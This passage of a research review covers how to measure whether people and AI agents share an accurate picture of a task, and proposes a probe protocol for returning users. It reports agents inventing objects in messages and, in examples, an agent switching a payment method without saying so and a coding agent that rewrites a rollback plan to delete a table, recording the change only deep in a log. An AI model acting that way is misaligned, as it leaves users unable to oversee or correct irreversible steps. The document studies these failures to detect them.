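If Robot One believes Robot Two is in the Beta wing of a spacecraft, it stores that belief as a logical statement. A researcher can read the statement and compare it with Robot Two's actual position without questioning anyone.

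The framework allows for a shared mental model of the whole team, which would include what the people believe and how far everyone's beliefs match. The experiment tested only a model shared between the robots. Each participant played an astronaut in a virtual-reality spacecraft. The main task was to mark rocks and radiation zones on a map as a rover announced their coordinates once a minute. Meanwhile, fuel tubes in three wings kept breaking. The participant had to switch off each damaged tube so that a robot could repair it, and switch it back on afterward.

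In one condition, the two robots shared a single store of knowledge, so whatever one learned, the other knew immediately. In the other condition, each robot had its own store, and the robots could not talk to each other. Participants could tell one robot what the other was doing, but few did. All the robots used the same rules to choose their next action.

| | Separate knowledge | Shared knowledge |
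|---|---|---|
| Accuracy on the map task | 63% | 81% |
| Tubes repaired | 35% | 54% |
| How long the team kept going | 516 seconds | 689 seconds |
| Participant's self-rated situation awareness | 5.73 | 5.59 |

The first three differences were statistically significant. Robots with separate knowledge usually had outdated information about each other's positions, so they were more likely to end up in the same wing while tubes broke elsewhere. Robots with shared knowledge needed less supervision, which left the participant more time for the map.

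Gervits and colleagues recruited 36 people but analysed a small sample of 26, with 13 in each condition. They excluded eight people because their session was very short or they scored zero on the map task. Session length and map score both measure performance, so these exclusions could have biased the comparison if more of the eight came from one condition than the other.

The larger limitation for studying divergence is that the robots' stores did not represent what the participant knew or wanted. The experiment shows that people do better when their robots agree with each other, but not whether the people agreed with the robots. The only measure of participants' awareness was SART, the self-rating that other research has found to be a poor guide to what people know. The researchers suggest adding a freeze probe such as SAGAT.

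A single store also makes the robots agree even when they are wrong. If a faulty sensor adds a false statement, both robots will use it. Most language-model agents don't use such a store. A designer could require an agent to keep a table of facts about the job, but a researcher would then have to check whether the agent's actions followed the table.

### When agents tell each other about things that neither has seen

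*Embodied Multi-Agent Coordination by Aligning World Models Through Dialogue* (Dongre and Hakkani-Tür, 2026) measured how two language-model agents' pictures of a simulated house changed as they worked. One agent controlled a four-legged robot and the other a humanoid. They started in different rooms and had to carry out instructions such as putting an apple on the kitchen counter. Each had its own record of the rooms, furniture and objects it had seen, and in some conditions they could send each other messages.

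The researchers calculated two scores. *Observation convergence* compares what the agents have seen for themselves:

observation convergence = things both have seen / things at least one has seen

*Belief convergence* uses the same formula, but adds to each agent's set everything its partner has mentioned to it. Subtracting the first score from the second gives the *alignment gap*, which is meant to show how much the agents' messages made their pictures of the task more alike.

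Suppose both agents have seen a table, a shelf and a lamp. The robot has also seen a cup, and the humanoid has also seen a book. They have three things in common out of five, so observation convergence is 3/5 = 0.6. The robot then sends some messages:

| What happens | Belief convergence | Alignment gap |
|---|---|---|
| No messages | 3/5 = 0.60 | 0 |
| The robot mentions the cup | 4/5 = 0.80 | +0.20 |
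| The robot also mentions three objects that neither has seen | 4/8 = 0.50 | −0.10 |

The message adds the three unseen objects to the humanoid's set but not to the robot's, which contains only what the robot has seen or been told. This makes the two sets less alike, which cancels the benefit of learning about the cup.

This happened on a large scale in the experiment. The main results for agents using Claude 3.5 Sonnet were:

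| | No messages | Messages |
|---|---|---|
| Both agents chose the same action at the same moment | 94% | 1.5% |
| Tasks completed | 71% | 53% |
| Observation convergence | 0.92 | 0.67 |
| Belief convergence | 0.92 | 0.51 |
| Belief convergence without references to things neither had seen | 0.92 | 0.86 |

The last figure for agents with messages is the sum of 0.67 and the published gap of 0.19. Messages would have brought the agents' pictures closer together without the references to unseen things. The gap with those references included was −0.15. It was positive early in the tasks and turned negative as the references accumulated.

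Of the 511 references to objects in the agents' messages, 337 (66 percent) were to things that neither agent had seen. Only 59 were to things that the sender had seen and the receiver had not. Dongre and Hakkani-Tür describe the 337 as hallucinated or forecast, so some may have been reasonable guesses about what the agents would find. The result is still a reason to distrust an agent's statements about its surroundings, although these agents used models that are old by late 2026 standards.

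The silent agents nearly always chose the same action, so they presumably searched the same places and saw the same things. Their high observation convergence was therefore not a sign of good teamwork. Agents that talked divided up the work, so some of the fall in convergence from 0.92 to 0.67 may be healthy specialisation, but these agents still completed fewer tasks. The researchers blame the invented references, which is plausible, but they did not test this by rerunning the tasks without them. The success rates also don't correspond to whole numbers of tasks out of the stated sample of 80, though they would fit a sample of 51.

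One weakness of belief convergence as a measure of divergence is that it can reward a shared mistake. In the example with the cup, if the humanoid repeats the names of the three unseen objects back to the robot, they enter both sets, and belief convergence rises from 0.50 to 0.88 (7/8). The agents' pictures now match more closely, but only because both contain the same three invented objects. In one actual run, both agents wrongly came to treat a task as complete, and they scored zero. The version of the score that leaves out unseen objects avoids this problem, so researchers should report both versions.

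The other weakness is that the sets record only which things an agent has seen or heard about, and nothing is ever removed from them. Once both agents have seen the breaker, it counts as common knowledge from then on, even if one agent believes it is open and the other believes it is closed. To detect that difference, a researcher would have to compare facts such as "the breaker is closed" and replace them when the situation changes.

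A score that can't fall is even less suitable for measuring drift. *Communication to Completion* (Lu, Wang and colleagues, 2025) simulated teams of software agents and gave each agent an "Alignment Factor" to represent its understanding of a task. The factor starts at 0.3, and the simulator raises it when the agent receives a useful message but never lowers it. The score would therefore stay the same even if a change of plan made the agent's understanding obsolete.

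The simulator also multiplies an agent's working hours by this factor to calculate its progress, so ten hours count as three at 0.3 and six at 0.6. Agents with higher scores progress faster because Lu and colleagues built the simulation that way, so the results can't show that better understanding makes real teams more efficient.

### What studies of people and AI have compared

*The role of shared mental models in human-AI teams* concluded in 2022 that researchers lacked effective ways to measure mental models shared by people and AI, and used terms inconsistently. "Shared" has meant something different in nearly every study since the start of the decade.

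*Let's Think Together!* studied teams of three with one, two or no AI teammates in NeoCITIES, a simulation in which teammates allocate scarce emergency resources under time pressure. Human-AI teams developed their understanding through a similar process to all-human teams, but they trusted their AI teammates less, and the similarity of their mental models was inconsistent. The similarity result is hard to interpret. A team with two AI teammates has only one person, so scoring its similarity requires something to stand for the AI's mental model. The score could describe the people, the AI or both, depending on what is used.

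Srivastava, Lilly and Feigh, at Georgia Tech, took a more direct approach in *Improving Human Situation Awareness in AI-Advised Decision Making*. Ninety participants made an initial decision about whether a spacecraft should go ahead with landing a probe on Mars, then saw the recommendation of a supposed AI adviser. The researchers counted each match between the initial decision and the recommendation as evidence of shared situation awareness.

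Participants who received information about dust storms, satellites and other conditions matched the adviser's choice about 80 to 95 percent of the time, compared with about 60 to 85 percent for those who did not. But the adviser was a script that always gave the correct answer, so the experiment measured participants' accuracy and could not detect a shared mistake. A participant could also match the adviser's choice by luck or for different reasons.

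The study does show why researchers should question people both before and after they read an agent's report, such as at a shift handover. Once participants had seen the adviser's recommendation and could change their minds, their final decisions matched it about 90 percent of the time in every group. Those who knew least about the conditions had switched to the adviser's answer more often. If Srivastava and colleagues had recorded only the final decisions, all the groups would have seemed to share the adviser's understanding equally.

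In *Towards Shared Mental Models in Human-AI Teams*, Walsh and Feigh (2023) controlled the participants' and the AI's models instead of measuring them. Some participants in a map-based task received full instructions about the task and their AI teammate, while others received incomplete ones. A quiz was used to check what participants had understood. Walsh and Feigh programmed the AI's "team model" so that one version of the AI chose actions to maximise the team's score and the other maximised only its own.

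In preliminary results, participants performed 12.8 percent worse when their picture of the task was incomplete, and 22.2 percent worse when their picture of the AI was incomplete too. The AI that maximised the team's score saved participants about eight seconds and five clicks but did not significantly improve their performance. These results suggest that understanding their AI teammate helps people. Walsh and Feigh compared groups of participants and never scored a person's model against the AI's, so we can't tell from the results how similar the two models were.

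In a 2025 experiment, Narayanan and Feigh again set the models in advance (*Impact of Team Models in Hierarchical Human-Agent Decision-Making Teams*). Each participant managed two AI agents after a storm, one that suggested where to deliver food and one that suggested where to put a generator. Each agent also gave the manager a map that combined information about flooding and no-go areas. The researchers programmed the agents either to process this information in the same way or to produce conflicting maps. They explained the inconsistency and its effect on the maps to some managers but not to others.

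Managers with an accurate picture of the agents made better decisions over time, without taking longer or reporting a heavier workload. The study compared managers who had the explanation with managers who did not, and only the two agents' models could match or conflict. When the researchers made the agents compatible, the agents' maps were identical in all 12 tasks and wrong in six. When the maps conflicted, the manager could at least see that one of them had to be wrong.

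## How could a person's beliefs be compared with an agent's task state?

In most experiments on people and AI teammates, researchers decided in advance what each partner would know. Researchers who study software developers have instead let people work with a *coding agent*, a program that edits and runs code on request, and then tested what those people knew about the result.

### What developers know about code they delegated

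Qiao, Haque and Hundhausen (2026), in *Beyond the Prompt*, observed ten experienced developers as they used GitHub Copilot to add features to an unfamiliar program of about 67,000 lines. The researchers measured performance by how many of 136 automated tests each developer's code passed. After each task, the developers explained their approach and how their solution worked. Three language models graded the explanations of the solution against the code each developer had submitted, so a developer could not earn a good grade with a general account of how such a feature should work.

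One developer passed 112 tests but scored 0 out of 14 for understanding, and said, "I didn't really look at any files." Another passed only 31 tests but scored 10 for understanding. The other eight were in the top half of the group on both measures or the bottom half on both.

The zero is the more striking result because a score of 10 was not unusual. Five of the ten developers scored 10 or more, and the four who did worse on both measures still averaged 8.5. The developer who passed 31 tests also can't have finished the second task, because the first two tasks together had 38 tests. One person's zero doesn't show how often people produce working code without understanding any of it. But the developer who scored zero had asked the agent to check its own work in about 30 percent of prompts, so requests for checks don't show that a user understands the work.

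Balepur, Baumler and colleagues (2026), in *(Im)Paired Programming*, ran a larger, randomised comparison. Fifty-four students built a web game similar to noughts and crosses. Some had an agent that edited their code directly. The others had a chatbot that gave only short, general examples, so they had to write or adapt the code themselves. All then answered questions about their own code. The students with the agent built more complete games but scored much lower on the questions. They recognised that they understood their code less well, yet preferred the agent.

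In *The Comprehension Gap in LLM-Assisted Software Development*, Oertel, Klünder and Hebig (2026) had 35 people write one piece of code alone and another with help from a language-model chatbot. The researchers then planted errors in both pieces and in a third that the participants had never seen.

| Code | Planted errors found | Average search time |
|---|---|---|
| Written alone | 88.5% | 2 min 3 s |
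| Written with the chatbot | 80.0% | 2 min 33 s |
| Never seen before | 66.9% | 4 min 8 s |

The chatbot saved about ten minutes of programming per task and added half a minute of searching afterward. But each task involved only one short block of code, and three participants expected the gap in understanding to grow with the size of the job.

Participants' ratings of their own understanding were somewhat useful. People who rated their understanding one point higher on a five-point scale took about 20 percent less time per error. However, 18 of the 33 people who gave ratings rated both pieces of code the same.

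All three studies mainly tested slow knowledge, meaning how the code works. A developer who comes back to an agent after a break also needs fast knowledge, which covers what the agent has done, what it has changed and what it is about to do.

### Silent defects and visible failures

*Looks Fine to Me* (Dissanayake, Weerasinghe and colleagues, 2026) tested whether people notice when an agent's work is wrong. Thirty-six participants each did six short programming tasks with an agent. In two tasks, the agent's code was correct. In two others, it contained a defect that made an automatic check fail, and a comment explained the problem. In the remaining two, the code contained a silent defect, one that did not make the check fail.

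Participants readily identified the visible failures, but they fixed the silent defect in only 28 of 71 attempts. Most of them had looked further than the automatic check:

| Stage | Attempts that reached it |
|---|---|
| Made at least one additional check | 65 |
| Tested a risk specific to the task | 40 |
| Produced evidence that exposed the defect | 35 |
| Recognised the defect | 30 |
| Fixed it | 26 |

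The other two fixes came about differently. In one task, code meant to total a member's charges ignored refunds. Rerunning the supplied example would not expose the error, but a test with one charge and an equal refund would, because the balance should then be zero.

Participants' confidence was a poor indicator of whether they had caught the defect. They rated their confidence at 4 or 5 out of 5 in 34 of the 43 attempts in which they missed it. They also spent less time on those attempts, averaging 5.8 minutes, compared with 10.8 when they caught it.

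Seeing a failure may make people more careful, but perhaps only briefly. When a silent defect came immediately after a visible failure, participants fixed it in 12 of 24 attempts. When a task with correct code came in between, they fixed it in 1 of 11. Those 11 attempts came from only six people, and some defects were much harder to find than others, so this result needs to be replicated.

When the plan changes, a user's understanding of the job can go out of date without any check failing. Asking users how confident they are would probably not reveal this either.

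### How users lose track of a running agent

Pu, Cai and colleagues (2026), in *Too Long to Watch, Too Short to Leave*, interviewed 12 people who use agents every day. Ten often watched the agent work to catch mistakes, but they mostly found its running commentary unreadable. One said, "I don't know what it's doing." Eleven reported switching to other work while they waited. When people came back, they had to piece together what had happened.

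The difficulty is greater for people who can't see the screen. In *Morae*, Peng, Li and colleagues (2025) gave four blind or low-vision people an agent that operates websites for a week. The participants had trouble following its actions and wanted more ways to check for errors. In 13 percent of the tasks that the agent could attempt, several options fitted the request, such as two equally cheap hotels, and the agent picked one without asking.

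A report that a job is finished can also leave out how the agent finished it. In an example from *SPEAR* (2026), a user asks an agent to book a flight. The company's payment account has expired, so the agent pays another way and reports that everything is set. The user correctly believes that the flight is booked but doesn't know that the payment method changed.

Users and designers see the problem too. *Hedwig* (Shukla, Feng and colleagues, 2026) surveyed 21 programmers who use coding agents, and 12 said a leading concern was that their own understanding of the code was eroding. In *Understanding User Experiences of Computer Use Agents*, Liang, Barik and colleagues (2026) first listed design issues by reviewing 11 existing agents. They made the user's mental model a main category only when they revised the list after interviewing practitioners.

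### A protocol for questioning both partners

The protocol below is a proposal that combines methods researchers have used separately. It is meant to show where a user and an agent differ about a job, and which of them is right.

The researcher begins by listing the facts that both must share. Seven kinds cover most jobs:

| Kind of fact | Example question | Source of the correct answer |
|---|---|---|
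| Goal | What has to be true when the job is finished? | The written request and the person who made it |
| Constraints | What must the agent not do? | Instructions, permissions and deadlines |
| Done | Which steps are complete? | The environment |
| Pending | What remains? | The environment, compared with the goal |
| Changed | What differs from the original plan? | Earlier and current versions of the plan and files |
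| Assumed | What is the agent relying on without having checked it? | The action log, then a direct check |
| Next step | What will the agent do next? | A copy of the agent running in isolation |

In *Calm Agent*, Jin, Fu and colleagues (2026) similarly describe a delegated task as a goal, constraints, a current state, available actions and a history. They argue that returning users should be able to understand a task's state without rereading its history. The list above has separate rows for changes and assumptions because a returning user is especially likely to miss them.

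The goal needs different treatment from the other kinds of item, which the user can be wrong about. If she has changed her mind about the goal since writing the request, her latest answer is correct and the written request is out of date.

The probe itself has six steps:

1. Before the job starts, the researcher writes several questions of each kind, with fixed options that include "don't know". New questions may be necessary if the plan changes.
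2. When the user returns, the researcher pauses the agent and saves a snapshot of the environment and the agent record, both from the same moment.
3. The user answers without seeing the agent's messages or files. A copy of the agent answers the same questions separately, with its tools switched off so that it can't look anything up or change anything.
4. The researcher works out the correct answers from the sources in the table.
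5. The researcher compares the user's answers with the correct ones, the agent's answers with the correct ones, and the user's answers with the agent's.
6. The researcher shows the user every question that either partner got wrong, and the agent resumes once the user has dealt with them.

Step 3 uses the agent's answer as a measure of how it represents the task, but its plan or memory may contain something different. *ContextFlow* (2026) describes how such sources can conflict inside a single household robot. The researcher can use the snapshot to check for a conflict afterwards.

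Step 4 matters because an agent's own report is not ground truth. Peng and colleagues' agent reported completing 484 of 576 feasible requests, and the researchers then had annotators examine screenshots and logs to judge whether each of those tasks was really complete.

Some questions, such as which files the agent has changed, have a list as their answer. *FleetScape* (2026), a study of an interface for supervising drones, scores SAGAT answers of this kind with the overlap formula that Pathfinder uses for networks. The formula divides the number of items in both the answer and the log by the number in either. If the agent changed files A, B and C and the user names A, B and D, the score is 2/4 = 0.5. Both the missed file, C, and the wrongly named file, D, lower the score.

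### A database migration

Suppose a developer asks a coding agent to move an online shop's orders from an old database table to a new one. They agree on a rollback plan, which is to keep the old table for a week and switch back to it if something goes wrong.

Overnight, the agent finds that the disk is too full to keep both tables. It changes the plan so that it will delete the old table as soon as the last service has switched to the new one, and the team will rely on last night's backup instead. The agent records this in the middle of a long log, which the developer doesn't read. When she returns in the morning, the researcher asks her and a copy of the agent ten questions.

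| Question | Developer | Agent | Correct answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Which records have to move? | Orders | Orders | Orders |
| 2. May the shop go offline? | No | No | No |
| 3. Has the agent copied all the old orders? | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| 4. Has the new table passed its tests? | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| 5. Which service still uses the old table? | Invoicing | Invoicing | Invoicing |
| 6. When must changes stop today? | 16:00 | 18:00 | 16:00 |
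| 7. How would the team undo the move? | Switch to the old table | Restore the backup | Restore the backup |
| 8. Would that lose today's new orders? | No | Yes | Yes |
| 9. What happens to the old table after invoicing switches? | It stays for a week | The agent deletes it | The agent deletes it |
| 10. Is last night's backup complete? | Yes | Yes | No |

The developer learned about the new deadline in a meeting that morning, but the agent doesn't know about it. The backup stopped partway because the disk was full, and neither of them has checked the backup.

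Both partners are right on five questions, only the developer on one and only the agent on three. They give the same wrong answer on one. The scores are:

- Person with world: the developer is right on 5 + 1 = 6 questions, so her accuracy is 0.6.
- Agent with world: the agent is right on 5 + 3 = 8 questions, so its accuracy is 0.8.
- Person with agent: they give the same answer on 5 + 1 = 6 questions, so their agreement is 0.6.

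Their *accurate agreement*, the share of questions on which both are right, is 0.5. (These categories are those of Jones and Endsley's five outcomes for pairs of people, although no question here drew two different wrong answers.)

Leaving out any comparison would hide a problem. If the researcher compared only the developer with the agent, the backup would look safe because both say it is complete. Testing only the developer would not show that the agent plans to work past the deadline. Testing only the agent would give a fairly good score of 0.8 but would not show that its user expects a different rollback plan.

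### How little ten questions settle

Ten questions are only a sample of what a researcher could ask about the migration. A *95% confidence interval* gives a range of values for the true proportion that are reasonably compatible with the sample. One standard version, the Wilson interval, is:

[p + z²/(2n) ± z√(p(1 − p)/n + z²/(4n²))] / (1 + z²/n)

Here p is the observed proportion, n is the number of questions and z is 1.96. The results are:

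| Score | Observed | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| Developer's accuracy | 0.6 | 0.31 to 0.83 |
| Agent's accuracy | 0.8 | 0.49 to 0.94 |
| Agreement | 0.6 | 0.31 to 0.83 |
| Accurate agreement | 0.5 | 0.24 to 0.76 |

The developer and the agent might therefore agree on less than a third of the relevant facts or on more than four-fifths. If they agreed on the same proportion of a hundred questions, the interval would still run from 0.50 to 0.69.

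The scores also don't show that the agent is more accurate about the job than the developer. They disagreed on four questions, and the agent was right on three. If each were equally likely to be right whenever they disagreed, the chance of a split at least this uneven, in either direction, would be 10 in 16.

The intervals are probably also too narrow. The formula treats the questions as independent, but the developer got questions 7, 8 and 9 wrong all because she didn't know the plan had changed. A researcher who had asked only one question about the rollback plan would have given her a higher score for the same knowledge.

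This uncertainty limits conclusions about the job as a whole and about whether agreement has fallen since yesterday, but it doesn't weaken the individual findings. For example, the developer said that the old table would stay for a week, and the agent is about to delete it. That conflict is reason enough to act without asking another ninety questions.

### Weighting by consequence

A simple average treats the deletion of the old table as no more important than the name of the service that still uses it. The researcher can instead give each question a weight that reflects how much harm a wrong belief could do:

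weighted accuracy = weights of the questions answered correctly / sum of all weights

Suppose question 9, about the deletion, has a weight of 11 and the other nine questions have a weight of 1 each, so the weights add up to 20. The developer answers six ordinary questions correctly and misses question 9, so weighting lowers her accuracy from 0.6 to 6/20 = 0.3. If she had known about the deletion but missed one more ordinary question, she would still have had six right answers, and her weighted accuracy would have been (5 + 11)/20 = 0.8.

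The weights are partly arbitrary. With a weight of 5 for question 9, her score would be 6/14 = 0.43. The researcher should therefore set the weights before seeing any answers and also report the unweighted scores.

Weights also go out of date when the plan changes. Under the original plan, an incomplete backup would have mattered little, because the team could have switched back to the old table. Once the agent changed the plan, the backup became the only way to recover the old orders. Question 10 should then have had a weight as high as question 9's, but if a researcher had set the weights the day before, it would still have been 1.

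Even with well-chosen weights, the score is an average, so enough correct answers about minor facts can offset a disastrous error. For steps that nobody can undo, it is safer to use a rule that the agent does not act until both partners have correctly answered what the step will do and how they would recover. Here the developer doesn't expect the deletion and both partners are wrong about the backup, and either error would be enough for the rule to stop it.

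### What does the agent think the user believes?

The agent could have told the developer about the new plan when she returned. Whether it had reason to depends on what it assumed she already knew. The researcher can test this by adding a *reverse probe*, in which the copy of the agent is asked to predict the developer's answers. This is the "understanding" comparison from Purnine and Carey's research on couples, with the agent doing the guessing.

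An agent that assumes its user knows everything it knows will predict that the user will answer each question as it would. In the example, those predictions would be right on six questions out of ten. The resulting score of 0.6 equals the agreement score, and the agent would get it without knowing anything about the developer's beliefs.

A better agent might notice that the developer had been away since before the plan changed and had not opened the log. It could then predict her wrong answers to questions 7, 8 and 9. It would still miss question 6, because it doesn't know about the new deadline, so it would score 0.9. Of the four questions on which the partners disagree, the first agent predicts none of her answers and the second predicts three, so these questions are the most informative part of a reverse probe.

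*BASIS* (2026) tests one part of this idea, whether language models can work out a user's mistaken belief from a request. In one example, the user makes a request because they believe a software package is missing. The package is already installed, but the program is running in a different environment, so doing exactly what the user asked won't fix the error. Models must give the user's belief and a solution separately. Separating the two would be useful here as well, because an agent could correctly predict that the developer expects to keep the old table and still delete it without telling her.

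*Inferring World Belief States in Dynamic Real-World Environments* (2026) is about robots that infer what a person knows about their surroundings. In earlier work, the same researchers compared several ways of predicting people's answers to situation awareness questions in a simulated kitchen that people could only partly see. Such predictions might eventually replace some questions, but until they are reliable, researchers have to keep checking them against people's actual answers.

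The developer can also predict the agent's answers, which would show whether she suspects that the agent has changed something.

### The burden on the user

Quizzing people every time they return to an agent would use up some of the time it saves them. At the pace researchers recommend for SAGAT, ten questions take up to two minutes. A developer who returns to an agent six times a day would spend up to 12 minutes answering questions, and she would have to stop thinking about the code each time.

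But she doesn't need ten questions every time. Three questions about irreversible steps would take about 36 seconds at the same pace, or less than four minutes a day. The researcher could keep the full set for long absences and changes of plan, and accept that some other differences will take longer to find. This timing fits what users say they want. Of the 21 programmers Shukla and colleagues surveyed, 11 preferred an agent to check in at important milestones, and another two only when something risky or unexpected happened.

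An agent can also help by pausing when the user has to make a choice. Peng and colleagues' agent, Morae, does this when, for example, several products are equally cheap. In a study with ten blind or low-vision people, participants completed more tasks with Morae than with other agents and made choices that suited them better.

Pu and colleagues built Sidecar, a second chat window that shows decisions the main agent has made and suggests things to consider while the user waits. The 16 people who tried it felt more involved and noticed gaps in their instructions, but their mental workload rose. Suggestions about distant steps took extra effort to interpret, which is a reason to keep most questions close to what the agent is about to do.

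### Who writes the questions?

If the coding agent wrote the questions, they would tend to cover what it had noticed and leave out what it had missed, even though it knows most about what it has done. An agent that assumes the backup is complete has no reason to ask about it, so both partners could get a perfect score even if the backup is incomplete.

A model other than the agent can write the questions. In Balepur and colleagues' study, GPT-4.1 powered the agent that edited the students' code, and GPT-5.2 wrote questions about each student's code. For questions about what the code did, GPT-5.2 filled in templates that a professional engineer had reviewed. To check that the wording didn't give the answers away, Balepur and colleagues had two students try a set of recall questions without seeing the code. The students got 38 percent right, below the 50 percent expected from guessing.

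This only reduces the problem, because both models come from OpenAI and may share some blind spots. The method also worked because the correct answers were in the code. A question writer who reads only the agent's log might never learn that the backup had failed. Machine-written probes for human partners could likewise miss anything the transcript leaves out.

Another option is to prepare a bank of questions before the job begins. *Predicting Situation Awareness from Physiological Signals* (2025) used 91 yes-or-no questions based on an analysis of the task, with 18 drawn at random for each freeze. A team that often moves databases could include "Is the latest backup complete?" in its bank. The agent would not choose the questions, and covering all seven kinds of fact would ensure that some questions concerned assumptions. A bank can't cover every change, so the best set would probably combine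 prepared questions with a few that a separate model writes from the snapshot.

### Can the questions change the agent?

Asking the working agent about the backup may prompt it to check, just as a probe may prompt a person, and it would then correct the mistake before anyone had measured it. *Beyond Memory* (2026) describes an agent that writes down its beliefs about a job and uses them to choose its next action, and warns that those beliefs may inherit the agent's errors. If such an agent wrongly answers that the backup is complete and records that answer, it may later treat it as an established fact.

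Questioning a copy, as in step 3, avoids both effects. The copy must not have access to the real database, or it could carry out the deletion itself.

With some commercial software, researchers can't copy an agent in the middle of a job. A separate model could instead read the agent's log and answer questions in its place, much as Sidecar reads the main agent's work without acting on it. This wouldn't disturb the agent, but the answers would be the second model's interpretation. A researcher who has to question the working agent can save some questions for the end of the job, as with human partners.

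### Could employers use the probes to monitor workers?

A manager who wants to rank staff would be tempted to use a record, collected several times a day, of what each developer didn't know. The probe needs honest answers, and developers who fear for their jobs may look things up, guess instead of choosing "don't know", or avoid delegating work they might be asked about. The scores would then be unfair and inaccurate.

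It makes more sense to use these scores to evaluate the handover than the person. The width of the intervals above is a strong reason not to rank people, since a developer who gets six out of ten questions right could have a true accuracy anywhere from about 31 to 83 percent. A low score may also be the agent's fault, as it partly was when the agent put a change of plan in the middle of a long log.

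One safeguard is to let the developer keep her answers and show the team only which facts caused trouble and how often. Another is for the software to delete individual answers once the partners have resolved their differences. But in a team of three, colleagues may easily guess who was wrong, and a company can break a promise not to look at the answers. Keeping the answers only on the developer's computer would protect her better, though this is harder if the software that writes the questions runs on someone else's servers.

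There is also little reason to collect more intimate data. Dissanayake and colleagues recorded participants' gaze, heart and breathing as well as their work. The heart and breathing measures did not distinguish people who fixed a silent defect from those who missed it, and gaze did not do so reliably. But records from ordinary tools can be revealing too. Hedwig, a coding agent built by Shukla and colleagues, learns when to ask for permission by using records that include how carefully a developer reviews changes. An employer could read the same records as a measure of diligence.

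### Which parts have researchers tested?

The evidence for the separate parts of the protocol is uneven:

| Part | What researchers have done | What remains to test |
|---|---|---|
| Freezing a task and questioning people | Many studies with SAGAT | Freezes when the partner is a coding agent |
| Questioning people about AI-written code | Balepur and colleagues; Qiao and colleagues | Questions about pending, changed and assumed facts |
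| Checking an agent's report against the outcome | Peng and colleagues | Checking its answers in the middle of a job |
| Predicting what a person believes | *BASIS* and the simulated kitchen | Predictions about a user who has been away from a long job |

The weights, the rule for irreversible steps, the privacy safeguards and the combination of all the parts are based on reasoning, not experiments. *Interactive Task Alignment as a POMDP* (2026) states that researchers had not yet measured users' and agents' shared understanding of a task as a separate capability. Its measures track whether conversation improves an agent's understanding of what the user wants. That covers the goal and perhaps the constraints, but not whether the user knows what the agent has since done.

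A direct test could randomly assign returning developers to the probe or to the agent's usual summary, with equal time for each. Someone other than the question writer would plant a harmful change in the agent's plan, and the researchers would count how many developers stopped it before an irreversible step. Suppose 60 percent would stop the change with the probe and 40 percent with the summary, which is roughly the rate at which people fixed silent defects in *Looks Fine to Me*. The study would need about 97 developers in each group to have an 80 percent chance of detecting that difference.
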